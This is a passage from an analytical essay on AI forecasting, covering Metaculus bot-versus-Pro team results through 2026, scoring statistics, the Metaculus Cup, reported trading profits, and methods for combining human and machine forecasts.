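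Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes the spring 2026 season. The bots got a new question every two hours, day and night, and had 90 minutes to answer it. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and another was how March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record. The Pros had three days for each of their questions and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying.

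For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. For questions about quantities, Metaculus averaged the members' probability distributions. In the end it could score 99 questions that both teams had answered.

Metaculus picked the ten members of the bot team by their results on 198 questions outside the comparison with the Pros. Picking them by their results on the compared questions would have favoured bots that got lucky on those questions, making the team look better than it was. The Pros had qualified through earlier tournaments, so their selection did not depend on the compared questions either.

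The 90-minute limit probably doesn't handicap the bots much, because a program can read hundreds of pages in that time. The bots also answered during the last 90 minutes of the Pros' three days, so they had the latest news, though the Pros could revise their forecasts until the question closed. The Pros' ability to confer was probably a bigger advantage, because each could learn from nine other skilled forecasters.

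The Pros also use language models, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of Metaculus's research. When the Pros' lead grew in 2025, Metaculus suggested better AI tools as one possible reason, but the Pros it asked gave more credit to learning to work as a team. The contest therefore compares skilled people who can use AI with AI working alone, and doesn't measure how well the same people would do without AI.

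The bots also had a technical advantage on some questions because they submit their distributions through a programming interface, while people have to draw theirs on a screen. On a question about aircraft deliveries, for example, a bot could put all its probability on whole numbers, which raised its score without making the forecast more accurate. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it finds them.

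### The head-to-head score

Metaculus compares the teams with a version of the logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are the ones given to the outcome that occurred. A positive score means the bots did better.

Suppose the bots give an event 60% and the Pros give it 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60 / 0.70) = −15.4. If it doesn't, the bots score 100 × ln(0.40 / 0.30) = +28.8, because they gave that outcome 40% and the Pros gave it 30%.

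The average score over many such questions depends on whose probabilities were closer to how often the events actually happen. If events like this happen 70% of the time, the bots average −2.2 points per question, and if they happen 60% of the time, the bots average +2.3. At 65%, the teams are almost level, even though the Pros do better on 65% of the questions, because their losses are larger than their wins. Similarly, in spring 2026 the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but their average lead was only 1.25 points.

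Luck has a large effect on these averages. Suppose the true probability is 70% on all 99 questions, and the Pros always forecast 70% while the bots always forecast 60%. The bots' expected average is −2.2, with a standard error of about 2 points, so a test at the usual 5% level would detect the Pros' advantage only about 18% of the time. One season can therefore reveal a large gap between the teams but will often miss a moderate one.

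### Six seasons of results

The table shows the bot team's average score in each season. The figures for the first four seasons come from *AI forecasting in 2026*, and Wilson published the summer 2026 result on 1 December. The summer interval is estimated from the p-value.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
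| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave the actual outcome 70%, the bots typically gave it about 57%. At −1.25, they would typically have given it 69%.

The bots seemed to fall further behind during the first year, although the intervals are wide and the gap may not have changed. If it did grow, part of the reason may be that Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice questions in 2025, after using only yes-or-no questions in the 2024 seasons. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions, −23.2 on numerical ones and −32.9 on multiple-choice ones.

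The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, too large to plausibly be luck. The mix of questions can't explain much of it. Spring 2026 had fewer multiple-choice questions, but if the bots had kept their 2025 score on each question type, the new mix would have raised their average only from −20.0 to about −18.7. Metaculus held a bot tournament in autumn 2025 but lists no result against the Pros for that season, so it's unclear when the bots caught up.

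The apparent progress from spring to summer 2026 was small and, Wilson reports, well within the range of chance (p = 0.784). The separate p-values, 0.247 for spring and 0.935 for summer, make the change look larger than it was because the spring test was one-sided and the summer test was two-sided. A two-sided test for spring would give about 0.49.

The summer interval is also wider than the spring one, so although the Pros' measured lead was smaller in summer, the summer data are compatible with a larger one. Combining the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives the Pros a lead of about 1 point, with an interval from about 4 points in the Pros' favor to about 2 in the bots' favor. This interval rules out gaps as large as those measured in 2024 and 2025, but not a small advantage for either side.

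### Why the best Pros still outrank every bot

Metaculus also ranks Pros and bots individually. In the second quarter of 2025, Pros took all ten of the top places. They took nine in spring 2026 and six in summer. Even in summer, when the teams were almost level, four Pros ranked above every bot.

One reason is that the other four Pros finished outside the top ten but still counted towards the Pro team's forecast. Pooling probably also helped the bots more than it helped the Pros. The Pros had already seen one another's forecasts, so each Pro's forecast was partly a group forecast. The bots worked separately, so their errors probably differed more and could cancel out.

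Suppose the individual Pros have an average Brier score of 0.14 and the variance between their forecasts is 0.01. The mean of their forecasts then scores 0.13. If the bots average 0.16 but have a variance of 0.03, the mean of their forecasts also scores 0.13. (Metaculus uses the median for yes-or-no questions, so the arithmetic isn't exact.) The spring results fit this explanation. The best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

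The individual ranking is less reliable than the team comparison. It adds up points over all questions, so a bot that leaves questions unanswered falls behind. In spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut had a better average than six of the ten Pros but came 15th because it had answered only 71 of the 99 questions. But the number of bots also grew from 96 in the second quarter of 2025 to 274 in summer 2026, which made it more likely that some bot would reach the top ten by luck. The Pros' fall from ten places to six may therefore overstate how much the best bots improved.

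The team of the ten best bots did much better than a team of all 274, which scored −12.1. Most of the 274 were much weaker than the top ten, and the median follows the middle of the group. If ten excellent bots forecast 90% and most of the others forecast about 65%, the median will be about 65%. In spring, more than a third of the bots were Metaculus's own simple ones, often with older models. Adding bots that season stopped helping at around ten, and larger teams did steadily worse up to a size of about 50.

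### Whether bots will pull ahead

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who doubt that superintelligent AI is near, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that good human forecasters are already close to the limit because most of the remaining error is due to chance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* disagrees with them on most subjects but calls this prediction a great test case. If AI forecasting reaches the level of the best people and then stops improving, other skills that depend on judgment may have a similar limit.

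Kapoor and Narayanan would expect the bots and the Pros to score about the same for two seasons, but this could also happen if the bots were improving and in the process of overtaking the Pros. The next few seasons should help distinguish these possibilities. If question scores vary as much as they did in spring 2026, Metaculus would need about 290 shared questions, or about three seasons' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 3 points.

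FutureEval's other trend line tracks individual language models with a simple prompt, and Metaculus projects that it will reach the Pros in mid-2027. In May 2026, the best of these models was still about 16 points behind the Pros on Metaculus's scale. This is consistent with the team results, because the bot team pools ten systems, most of which use more elaborate programs. In July, Astral Codex Ten adjusted the trend line for such programs and estimated that the best single bot would match the Pros in about six months.

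### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and ranks people and AI together. The best AI came eighth in summer 2025. In spring 2026, an AI from the startup Preseen came third, behind two people. In the summer 2026 Cup, which ended on 5 September, AI systems came first, second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times.

Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that together had raised more than $15 million. Hobbyists also made seven of the ten best bots in the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament.

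The win surprised Metaculus's forecasters. While the summer Cup was under way, they gave a 15% chance that a bot would win it and a 95% chance that one would win a Cup before 2030. A 15% chance comes up about one time in seven, so this one result is weak evidence that the forecasters underestimated the bots.

A Cup has only about fifty questions, which is too few to rank the leading forecasters reliably. In the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament, which scored bots on up to 297 questions, the ten best had average scores from 13.2 to 18.9, each with a confidence interval about 8.5 points wide. If scores in the Cup vary as much, its intervals would be about 21 points wide, and the order of the top ten would be mostly luck.

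Reaching the top ten at all takes more skill. Partway through the summer season, two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. With several hundred entrants, luck alone would usually produce no repeats. But another leading AI system from spring, also made by Preseen, had fallen to 40th.

The Cup also rewards frequent updates, because points go to the forecasters who are closest to the right answer for the longest time. Suppose a question is open for 60 days, and news on day 30 raises the chance of an event from 30% to 90%. A bot updates its forecast the same day, while a person takes five days to notice. If the event happens, the person scores 100 × ln(0.90 / 0.30) = 110 points less than the bot on each of those five days, which averages to about 9 points over the 60 days. A forecaster who gave 82% instead of 90% for the whole period would lose about as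 many points.

Updating promptly is useful to anyone who relies on a forecast, and it accounts for some of superforecasters' accuracy. But it also means a bot can win the Cup without having better judgment than a person who has read the same news. In FutureEval, by contrast, Metaculus scores only the forecasts in place when a question closes.

The AI entries can also read far more than people can. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen writes that its system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travel. He thinks AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He also reports that it can't open some web pages and is sometimes overconfident. He compares results like the Cup's to exhibition matches.

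The strength of the human field is uncertain too. The Hindustan Times points out that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and were competing for shares of only $5,000. Many entrants answer few questions, which makes a bot's rank look more impressive than it is. In spring 2026, one of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and among those it also came 33rd, in the bottom half. The same was true of Metaculus's bots in the two previous Cups.

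Despite these weaknesses, the summer result is some evidence that the best AI systems weren't much worse than the best human entrants. If they had been, AI would have been unlikely to hold half of the top ten places shortly before the season ended. But the Cup can't show that AI has overtaken the Pros, whose team finished slightly ahead in a better-controlled contest that same season. The autumn Cup opened on 28 August and runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026), so it isn't yet known whether AI can win twice in a row.

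### Reported trading profits

Some developers use their AI to look for mispriced prediction markets and bet on them. According to the Hindustan Times, FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the summer Cup, started with $100,000 on the exchange Kalshi in June and was up 6% by September. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch also told Astral Codex Ten that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the overall market rises or falls.

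Profits are attractive evidence of forecasting skill because a trader can't earn them by copying the market price. The trader has to disagree with the price and be right often enough to cover losses and the exchange's fees.

However, we mostly hear about the successes. A founder whose bot lost money has little reason to mention it at a conference, and nobody has published a list of everyone who tried. Suppose twenty firms trade with no skill, and their returns over three months typically vary by 6% either way. The chance that at least one gains 6% or more is about 97%. FutureSearch's result on Kalshi is therefore consistent with being the luckiest of a modest number of firms, but also with having a small but real advantage.

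Luck is a less plausible explanation for the $1.94 million, so the developer probably did find mispriced markets. In a fair market, no betting strategy has more than a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying a stake 55,000 times. Kalshi would need several hundred thousand customers willing to risk nearly everything repeatedly before luck could be expected to produce even a handful of such results.

Finding mispriced markets doesn't require forecasting better than the best people, though. Astral Codex Ten accepts the founders' accounts but argues that top human forecasters could probably make such profits too. A person may need several hours to find a mispriced market, and can bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can find and bet on hundreds of these markets a week. The Preseen developer said he couldn't repeat his success, because his AI had already taken the easiest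 profits and other people's AI systems were now competing for the rest.

A bot can make money while being less accurate than the market overall if its forecasts contain information that the price lacks, as the AIA Forecaster's did. Traders can choose to bet only when their forecast is far from the price, whereas a tournament scores forecasters on every question.

The test would be more informative if the developers announced a trading account in advance and published every trade, including the losing ones. The account should also start with a substantial sum, because profits made by betting a few dollars in obscure markets may not be repeatable with larger amounts.

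### Language models against market prices

Comparing forecasts with market prices on a fixed set of questions avoids the problem of hearing only from the winners. Such comparisons have made AI look much worse than the stories about profits do. On ForecastBench, Dominus found that most entries were less accurate than the market price and that none demonstrably beat it. The AIA Forecaster's live test was too small to show whether that system could beat the market price.

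Models without access to news do worse. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search or market prices. On questions that resolved after June 2025, a constant forecast equal to the overall share of "yes" answers would have scored 0.216. The four Claude models, from Anthropic, scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A large open model, Qwen 32B, did about as well as the constant forecast, and a smaller version did worse.

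Newer Claude models were no better than older ones, and one was slightly worse. Li and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that better reasoning doesn't produce better forecasters. Much of forecasting is reasoning about the latest news, which a model can't do without search. The AIA Forecaster did far worse without search in its live test.

Li and colleagues also assume that no Claude model was trained on the outcomes of markets that resolved after June 2025. But they list a training cutoff of January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6, so its training data could include some of them. This would make its score of 0.189 look better than it should. The study doesn't compare any model with Polymarket's prices, so it can't show whether a trader could have profited from the forecasts.

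In the Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, which Good Judgment cites, the AI did about as well as the market. But it relied heavily on trackers based on market prices. The forecasts of an AI that does this will rarely differ much from the market price, so someone who traded on them would have little to gain.

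## Combining human and machine forecasts

By summer 2026, Metaculus's bot team was almost level with its Pro Forecasters. An average of the two teams' forecasts may be better than either. Whether people still add accuracy once a machine can match them depends on how accurate each side is and how often they make the same mistakes. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict. In one, adding the best person's judgment to the best model's made the result worse. In the other, weak models improved human forecasts that were much better than their own.

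### Clinicians against formulas

The argument about human judgment and mechanical rules is much older than language models. The psychologist Paul Meehl started it in 1954 with his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of turning the same information into a prediction. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as thinking a case over informally, sometimes in discussion with colleagues. The mechanical method uses an equation or another fixed procedure. For example, a psychologist might read a prisoner's file and judge whether the prisoner will reoffend, while a formula adds up points for age and past convictions.

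*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled studies of human health and behaviour that had compared the two methods. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. The clinicians' informal method was more accurate in no more than 5% of the 136 studies, according to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, an online summary. In roughly half of the studies, neither method was clearly more accurate. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) reviewed 67 studies from 56 years and also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

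A common explanation is that people are good at collecting information but bad at combining it. Unlike a formula, a clinician weighs the same fact differently on different days. But if a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and the clinician knows that he broke his leg this morning, the clinician should overrule it. Psychologists call such exceptions broken-leg cases.

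These studies show which method to use if you can use only one. But a clinician who predicts less accurately than a formula may still know something that would improve it.

### The first experiments with language models

In late 2023, two research groups that shared several members tested people and language models together. The models they used are long out of date, but the study designs are still informative.

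In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked twelve models 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each model answered each question three times within two days of its opening. The researchers compared the median of these answers with the median human forecast. The 925 people in the tournament could choose which questions to answer.

The models' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.20 and the people's had 0.19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study could rule out only differences larger than about 0.08, and the models beat a constant forecast of 50% by only 0.05. The models also leaned towards "yes", with an average forecast of 57% when only 45% of the events happened. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, so combining its forecasts with those of eleven mostly weaker models may have made them less accurate.

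In the second part of the study, GPT-4 and Claude 2 each made a forecast, then received the median human forecast and could revise their own. The table shows their Brier scores.

| Model | First forecast | After seeing the human median | Plain average of first forecast and human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models' forecasts improved after they saw the human median, and they moved further when they had started further from it. But simply averaging a model's original forecast with the human median did slightly better than either model's revision. The researchers report that this difference is statistically significant, but they had not planned the test in advance and appear to have counted three runs of the same question as separate evidence. The human median may have helped mostly by giving the models recent news, because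 neither could search the web.

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave people a model as a forecasting assistant. The 991 participants, recruited online, forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to follow the habits of superforecasters. A second group could consult the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a much weaker model that wouldn't give forecasts.

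The table shows each group's error in standard deviations of the control group's errors, so lower is better. The last two columns leave out a question about the Bitcoin network's computing power that many participants seem to have misunderstood.

| Assistant | Average error of individuals, all six questions | Average error of individuals, five questions | Error of the group's median, five questions |
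|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Superforecasting instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Deliberately biased instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, the good assistant reduced individual errors by 24% and the bad one by 28%, relative to the control group. The Bitcoin question explains much of this surprising result. Many people's forecasts were far too low, and the bad assistant's bias happened to push them upwards. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by about 41% and the bad one by 29%.

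The biased assistant made individuals more accurate but nearly doubled the error of their median forecast (last column). People working with the weak model made larger errors, but in different directions, so they mostly cancelled out, whereas people with the biased assistant erred in the same direction. However, these results exclude a Bitcoin question that the researchers chose to drop only after seeing the data. With it included, the biased group had the best median of the three. The evidence that assistants damage group forecasts is therefore mixed.

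The control group also had an assistant of some kind, so the study doesn't show how people would have done without one. It also doesn't show what happens once the machine is as good as the person. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues suggest that the benefit of involving a person may be temporary, as it was in chess. They say a person could improve a chess computer's play from about 1994 to 2004, but not afterwards.

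### Thirty ventures and five thousand questions

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a study led from the University of Michigan, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) found a case in which adding human judgment already seemed to make forecasts worse. They had language models and people predict which of 30 technology projects, then raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, would raise the most. All of them worked from the same 500-word summaries, which left out the product names. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, making 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons among themselves. Three investors who had finished or nearly finished MBA training ranked all 30 projects from printed pages, on camera and without any technology.

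The researchers recorded all the rankings before the fundraising ended, then calculated their correlation with the actual order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

| Ranking | Correlation with the actual order |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, averaged | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor, averaged | 0.67 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
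| Managers | 0.19 |
| Worst investor | 0.04 |

Averaging the best investor's forecasts with the model's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", in which a person who checks a better machine's work reintroduces errors.

The result is less general than the name suggests. None of the three investors had a record as a forecaster, and with only 30 projects, even the gap between the best model and the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The researchers also gave the investors and the models equal weight. People who discuss a project with a model while ranking it might do better than an average calculated afterwards.

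Although the managers' rankings correlated poorly with the amounts raised, the five projects they ranked highest, which would matter to an investor, raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects did. The best investor's top five raised 50% as much. The managers made most of their mistakes among projects that raised little. But one project accounted for about 41% of what the top five raised, so this measure depends heavily on whether a ranking happened to put that project in its first five.

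*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) found the opposite. It used 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions that each already had a forecast from a prediction market, a forecasting crowd or a statistical model. Four open models answered the same questions without seeing that forecast or searching the web. A program learned from earlier questions how much weight to give each source.

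The best model had a Brier score of 0.0946, about 25% worse than the existing forecasts' 0.0757. Yet combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones improved on the existing score by 3.35%, to 0.0732 (95% confidence interval for the gain 1.8% to 4.9%). The gain was only about half as large when the models saw the existing forecast first, presumably because they moved towards it and became less independent.

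Adding the models' forecasts clearly improved the accuracy of Manifold's play-money forecasts but made no detectable difference to the accuracy of Polymarket's real-money prices. The program gave the models a combined weight of about 20% in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, and 3% in the quarter with the most. This is probably because a large crowd's forecast already reflects most of the information in a model's forecast.

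This test used past questions, so some outcomes may have leaked into the models' training data. To limit this, Tiwari and colleagues used only questions dated at least a month after each model's stated cutoff. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar but could have been due to chance. The models were fairly weak by 2026 standards, so a leading model with search might add more.

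According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, its chief executive, Warren Hatch, argued in the New York Times in February 2026 that superforecasters have an edge when data are sparse and circumstances are changing. That would be a good reason to combine people with a model, since a model that relies on past data should make errors there that people might not. Neither of the 2026 studies tested this claim. Tiwari and colleagues found that models add most where few people are forecasting, but a question with few forecasters can still have plenty of data.

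### When a second forecaster helps

All of these results fit one condition. Suppose the forecaster you already have is typically wrong by a and a newcomer is typically wrong by b, where both are the square root of the average squared error. Let r be the correlation between their errors, measured so that leaning the same way on every question also counts as correlation. If you give the newcomer a weight of w, the squared error of the combined forecast averages

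(1 − w)²a² + w²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab

When w is very small, the terms with w² hardly matter, and this is close to

a² − 2wa(a − rb)

The combination is better than the first forecaster alone if the part in brackets is positive, which means

r < a / b

A less accurate newcomer can still help if the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is lower than the ratio of the first forecaster's typical error to the newcomer's. Tiwari and colleagues express the same condition by saying that the newcomer's disagreements with the existing forecast must, on average, be in the direction of the truth.

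Suppose a machine and a person forecast a company's monthly sales. The machine is typically wrong by 30 units and the person by 40, so adding the person's forecast can improve on the machine's if the correlation between their errors is below 0.75. The table shows the typical error of the combined forecast at three levels of correlation.

| Correlation between errors | Error of a plain average | Best weight for the person | Error with that weight |
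|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27.3 | 33% | 26.2 |
| 0.6 | 31.4 | 17% | 29.5 |
| 0.9 | 34.1 | 0% | 30.0 |

When the person's and the machine's errors have a low correlation, even a plain average of their forecasts beats the machine alone. At a correlation of 0.9, the person makes nearly the same mistakes as the machine, only larger, so it is best to leave the person's forecast out. In the middle row, a plain average is worse than the machine alone, so a team that tried one would conclude that the person adds nothing, although giving the person's forecast a weight of 17% would have helped a little.

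In the ventures study, the best investor's ranking could add almost nothing to the model's. The equal-weight average of the two rankings had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual order, which implies that the rankings had a correlation of about 0.58 with each other (treating the ranks as ordinary scores). Adding the investor's ranking helps only if its correlation with the actual order, 0.45, is higher than the model's correlation with that order, 0.74, multiplied by the correlation between the two rankings. That product is about 0.43, so the investor barely passes. Equal weights lowered the correlation from the model's 0.74 to 0.67, and even the best possible weights would only have kept it at about 0.74.

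For the 4,974 questions, the ratio is about 0.89, so the best model could improve the existing forecasts if its errors had a correlation below 0.89 with theirs. That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because two sensible forecasters have highly correlated errors on yes-or-no questions, where neither can foresee luck. If both say about 70%, both are wrong by about 30 points when the event happens and by about 70 when it doesn't. This is one reason to expect gains of a few percent instead of the large ones in the first row of the table.

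Under this condition, people can still improve a forecast when machines are equally accurate. In that case a / b is 1, and combining the two helps unless their errors are identical. An average of Metaculus's bot and Pro teams in 2026 would therefore probably have beaten both, if only slightly. As machines improve, people's errors have to be less correlated with the machines' for combining to help. When the machine's typical error is half the person's, the correlation has to be below 0.5, which is hard to achieve on yes-or-no questions. This may be why human help stopped improving the play of chess programs.

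### Dividing the work

A forecasting team's simplest choice is to have the person and the machine forecast separately, then average the two forecasts. Forecasting separately keeps their errors as independent as possible. Equal weights are reasonable when both have similar records. If one is clearly better, the team needs weights calculated from past questions, as Alur and colleagues did for the AIA Forecaster and the market price. Tiwari and colleagues' program left the existing forecast unchanged until it had 150 resolved questions to learn from. Averaging typically fails because the team gives a much weaker forecaster equal weight or keeps last year's weights after the machine has improved.

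Another option is for a person to revise the machine's forecast. Top human forecasters already work with AI, and Telling the Future treats how much human supervision the machines still need as the open question. Revision is the best arrangement for broken-leg cases, when the person has information that the machine lacks. It usually fails because the person either drifts towards the machine's number and stops contributing anything independent, or overrules it on a hunch. To limit both problems, the team can have people write down their own forecast before they see the machine's, and give a specific reason for each change. The team should also score both the machine's original forecast and the revised one to find out whether the revisions help.

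People can also revise the program instead of its forecasts. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 people who had built prize-winning bots for recent tournaments. One of the most successful put much of his effort into helping his bot find unusual information. To answer a question about a number of cities, the bot took an image of a website's map and counted the dots. But the builders often added complicated features that didn't help, and tested their bots piecemeal. A person who can no longer correct a bot's forecasts may still notice that it can't read an important web page, though changing the bot without proper tests can waste months.

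Finally, a team can route questions by type, for example by giving the machine questions with long data series and giving people questions about new or fast-changing situations. This is sensible if Good Judgment is right about sparse data, and it avoids having both answer everything. However, the measured benefits of treating types differently are small. Tiwari and colleagues' program learned separate weights for each source of forecasts, which improved the Brier score by 0.0011 compared with one set of weights for all of them. That is less than half of the total gain from using the models.

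Routing questions by type tends to fail because a team has too few resolved questions of each type. Even if people and the machine were equally good at everything, a team that compared their scores on a dozen questions each about elections, epidemics and other topics would find an apparent winner on nearly every topic by chance. Tiwari and colleagues reduce this risk by giving a type's own record more weight as more of its questions resolve. With 10 resolved questions, that record gets 17% of the weight and the overall record gets the rest. The two get equal weight only at 50 questions. A team should also keep sending some questions of each type to both people and the machine, because otherwise it can't tell when the machine has become better at a type that only people answer.

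## Using AI forecasters to predict AI progress and distant events

Scoring an AI forecaster's predictions shows how much to trust it, but only after the questions resolve. AI forecasters have earned their reputation on questions that resolve within weeks or months. But people who plan around AI want to know what will happen by 2035 or 2040, and what a decision made today would change.

AI forecasters can answer questions about distant events in minutes. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The system gave 7% and listed 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since all three may have relied on the same facts. Nobody can check the answer until 2040.

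FutureSearch's system added that the target was extremely ambitious "without transformative AI acceleration", so its forecast about colds depends partly on a forecast about AI. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of greatly speeding up medical research in time, and the chance of colds halving is 22% if it does and 2% if it doesn't. The overall chance of halving is then 7%. If the chance of the speedup is 60% instead, the overall chance doubles to 14%. Many forecasts for 2040 depend on an AI timeline in this way, even when the question isn't about AI.

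### How well people forecast 25 years ahead

Few old long-range forecasts are good enough to grade. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many were too vague to judge, few included a confidence level, and most had no simple method to compare them with.

The best exception is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which countries' borders would change. By 2022 he could grade all these forecasts. The table shows their Brier scores, where lower is better.

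| Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rows give every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries that actually changed. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so beating it is impressive. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average of 72% to the countries that declared nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Border specialists did no better than anyone else.

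The nuclear result depends on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also chose topics that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and they warn against sweeping conclusions. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero.

AI progress is a much less favourable topic, because it is fast and human-level AI has no precedent. Tetlock's question about nuclear war is a closer comparison. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 to 0.73. A single outcome determined which group scored better, and the same will be true of forecasts about the arrival of AGI.

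### Why good scores over months don't settle the matter

Forecasters learn from feedback, but they get almost none on distant questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that they may even learn the wrong habits from short-range practice. For example, "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for the next three months but may be bad for the next twenty years.

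Short-range scores would barely reveal such a habit. Suppose an event has a 6% chance of happening each year, and a forecaster who leans towards the status quo says 3%. On one-year questions, this error costs an average of 0.0009 Brier points, which no tournament would detect. If the yearly chances are independent, the probability that an event happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

where f is the yearly chance. Over 14 years, 6% a year adds up to 58%, and 3% a year adds up to only 35%. Two forecasters who look equally good in every tournament could therefore differ by 23 points about 2040.

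People also find it difficult to add up probabilities over longer periods. Tetlock and colleagues used this formula to calculate 10-year and 25-year forecasts from participants' 5-year forecasts, then compared the results with the participants' own answers. Most people whose 5-year forecast was 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods.

AI systems have no track record of forecasting decades ahead, because language models that forecast well are only a few years old. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but it began in 2024, so its first ten-year questions will resolve in 2034. Good Judgment pointed out in spring 2026 that most of the questions resolved by then had the shortest horizons. The 2034 results will measure models from 2024, which developers will have replaced many times.

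### Testing models that know only the past

Researchers could avoid the wait by backtesting a model on events from past decades, but the training data of today's models usually includes the outcomes. The cleanest solution is to train a new model only on text from before a certain date. With a cutoff of 1930, the model could forecast events in 1940, 1955 and 1980, and researchers could grade the forecasts the same day.

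Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest such model they know of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) published before 1931. In an early test, they gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured the probability it assigned to the wording. That probability fell for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

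This differs considerably from a forecasting test. The model may assign a low probability to a sentence about a helicopter or a computer because the vocabulary is new, even if it would have given a sensible probability to a plain question about flying machines. In conversation, Talkie's answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. Many well-informed people in 1930 might not have predicted any better.

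Several obstacles stand in the way of a proper test:

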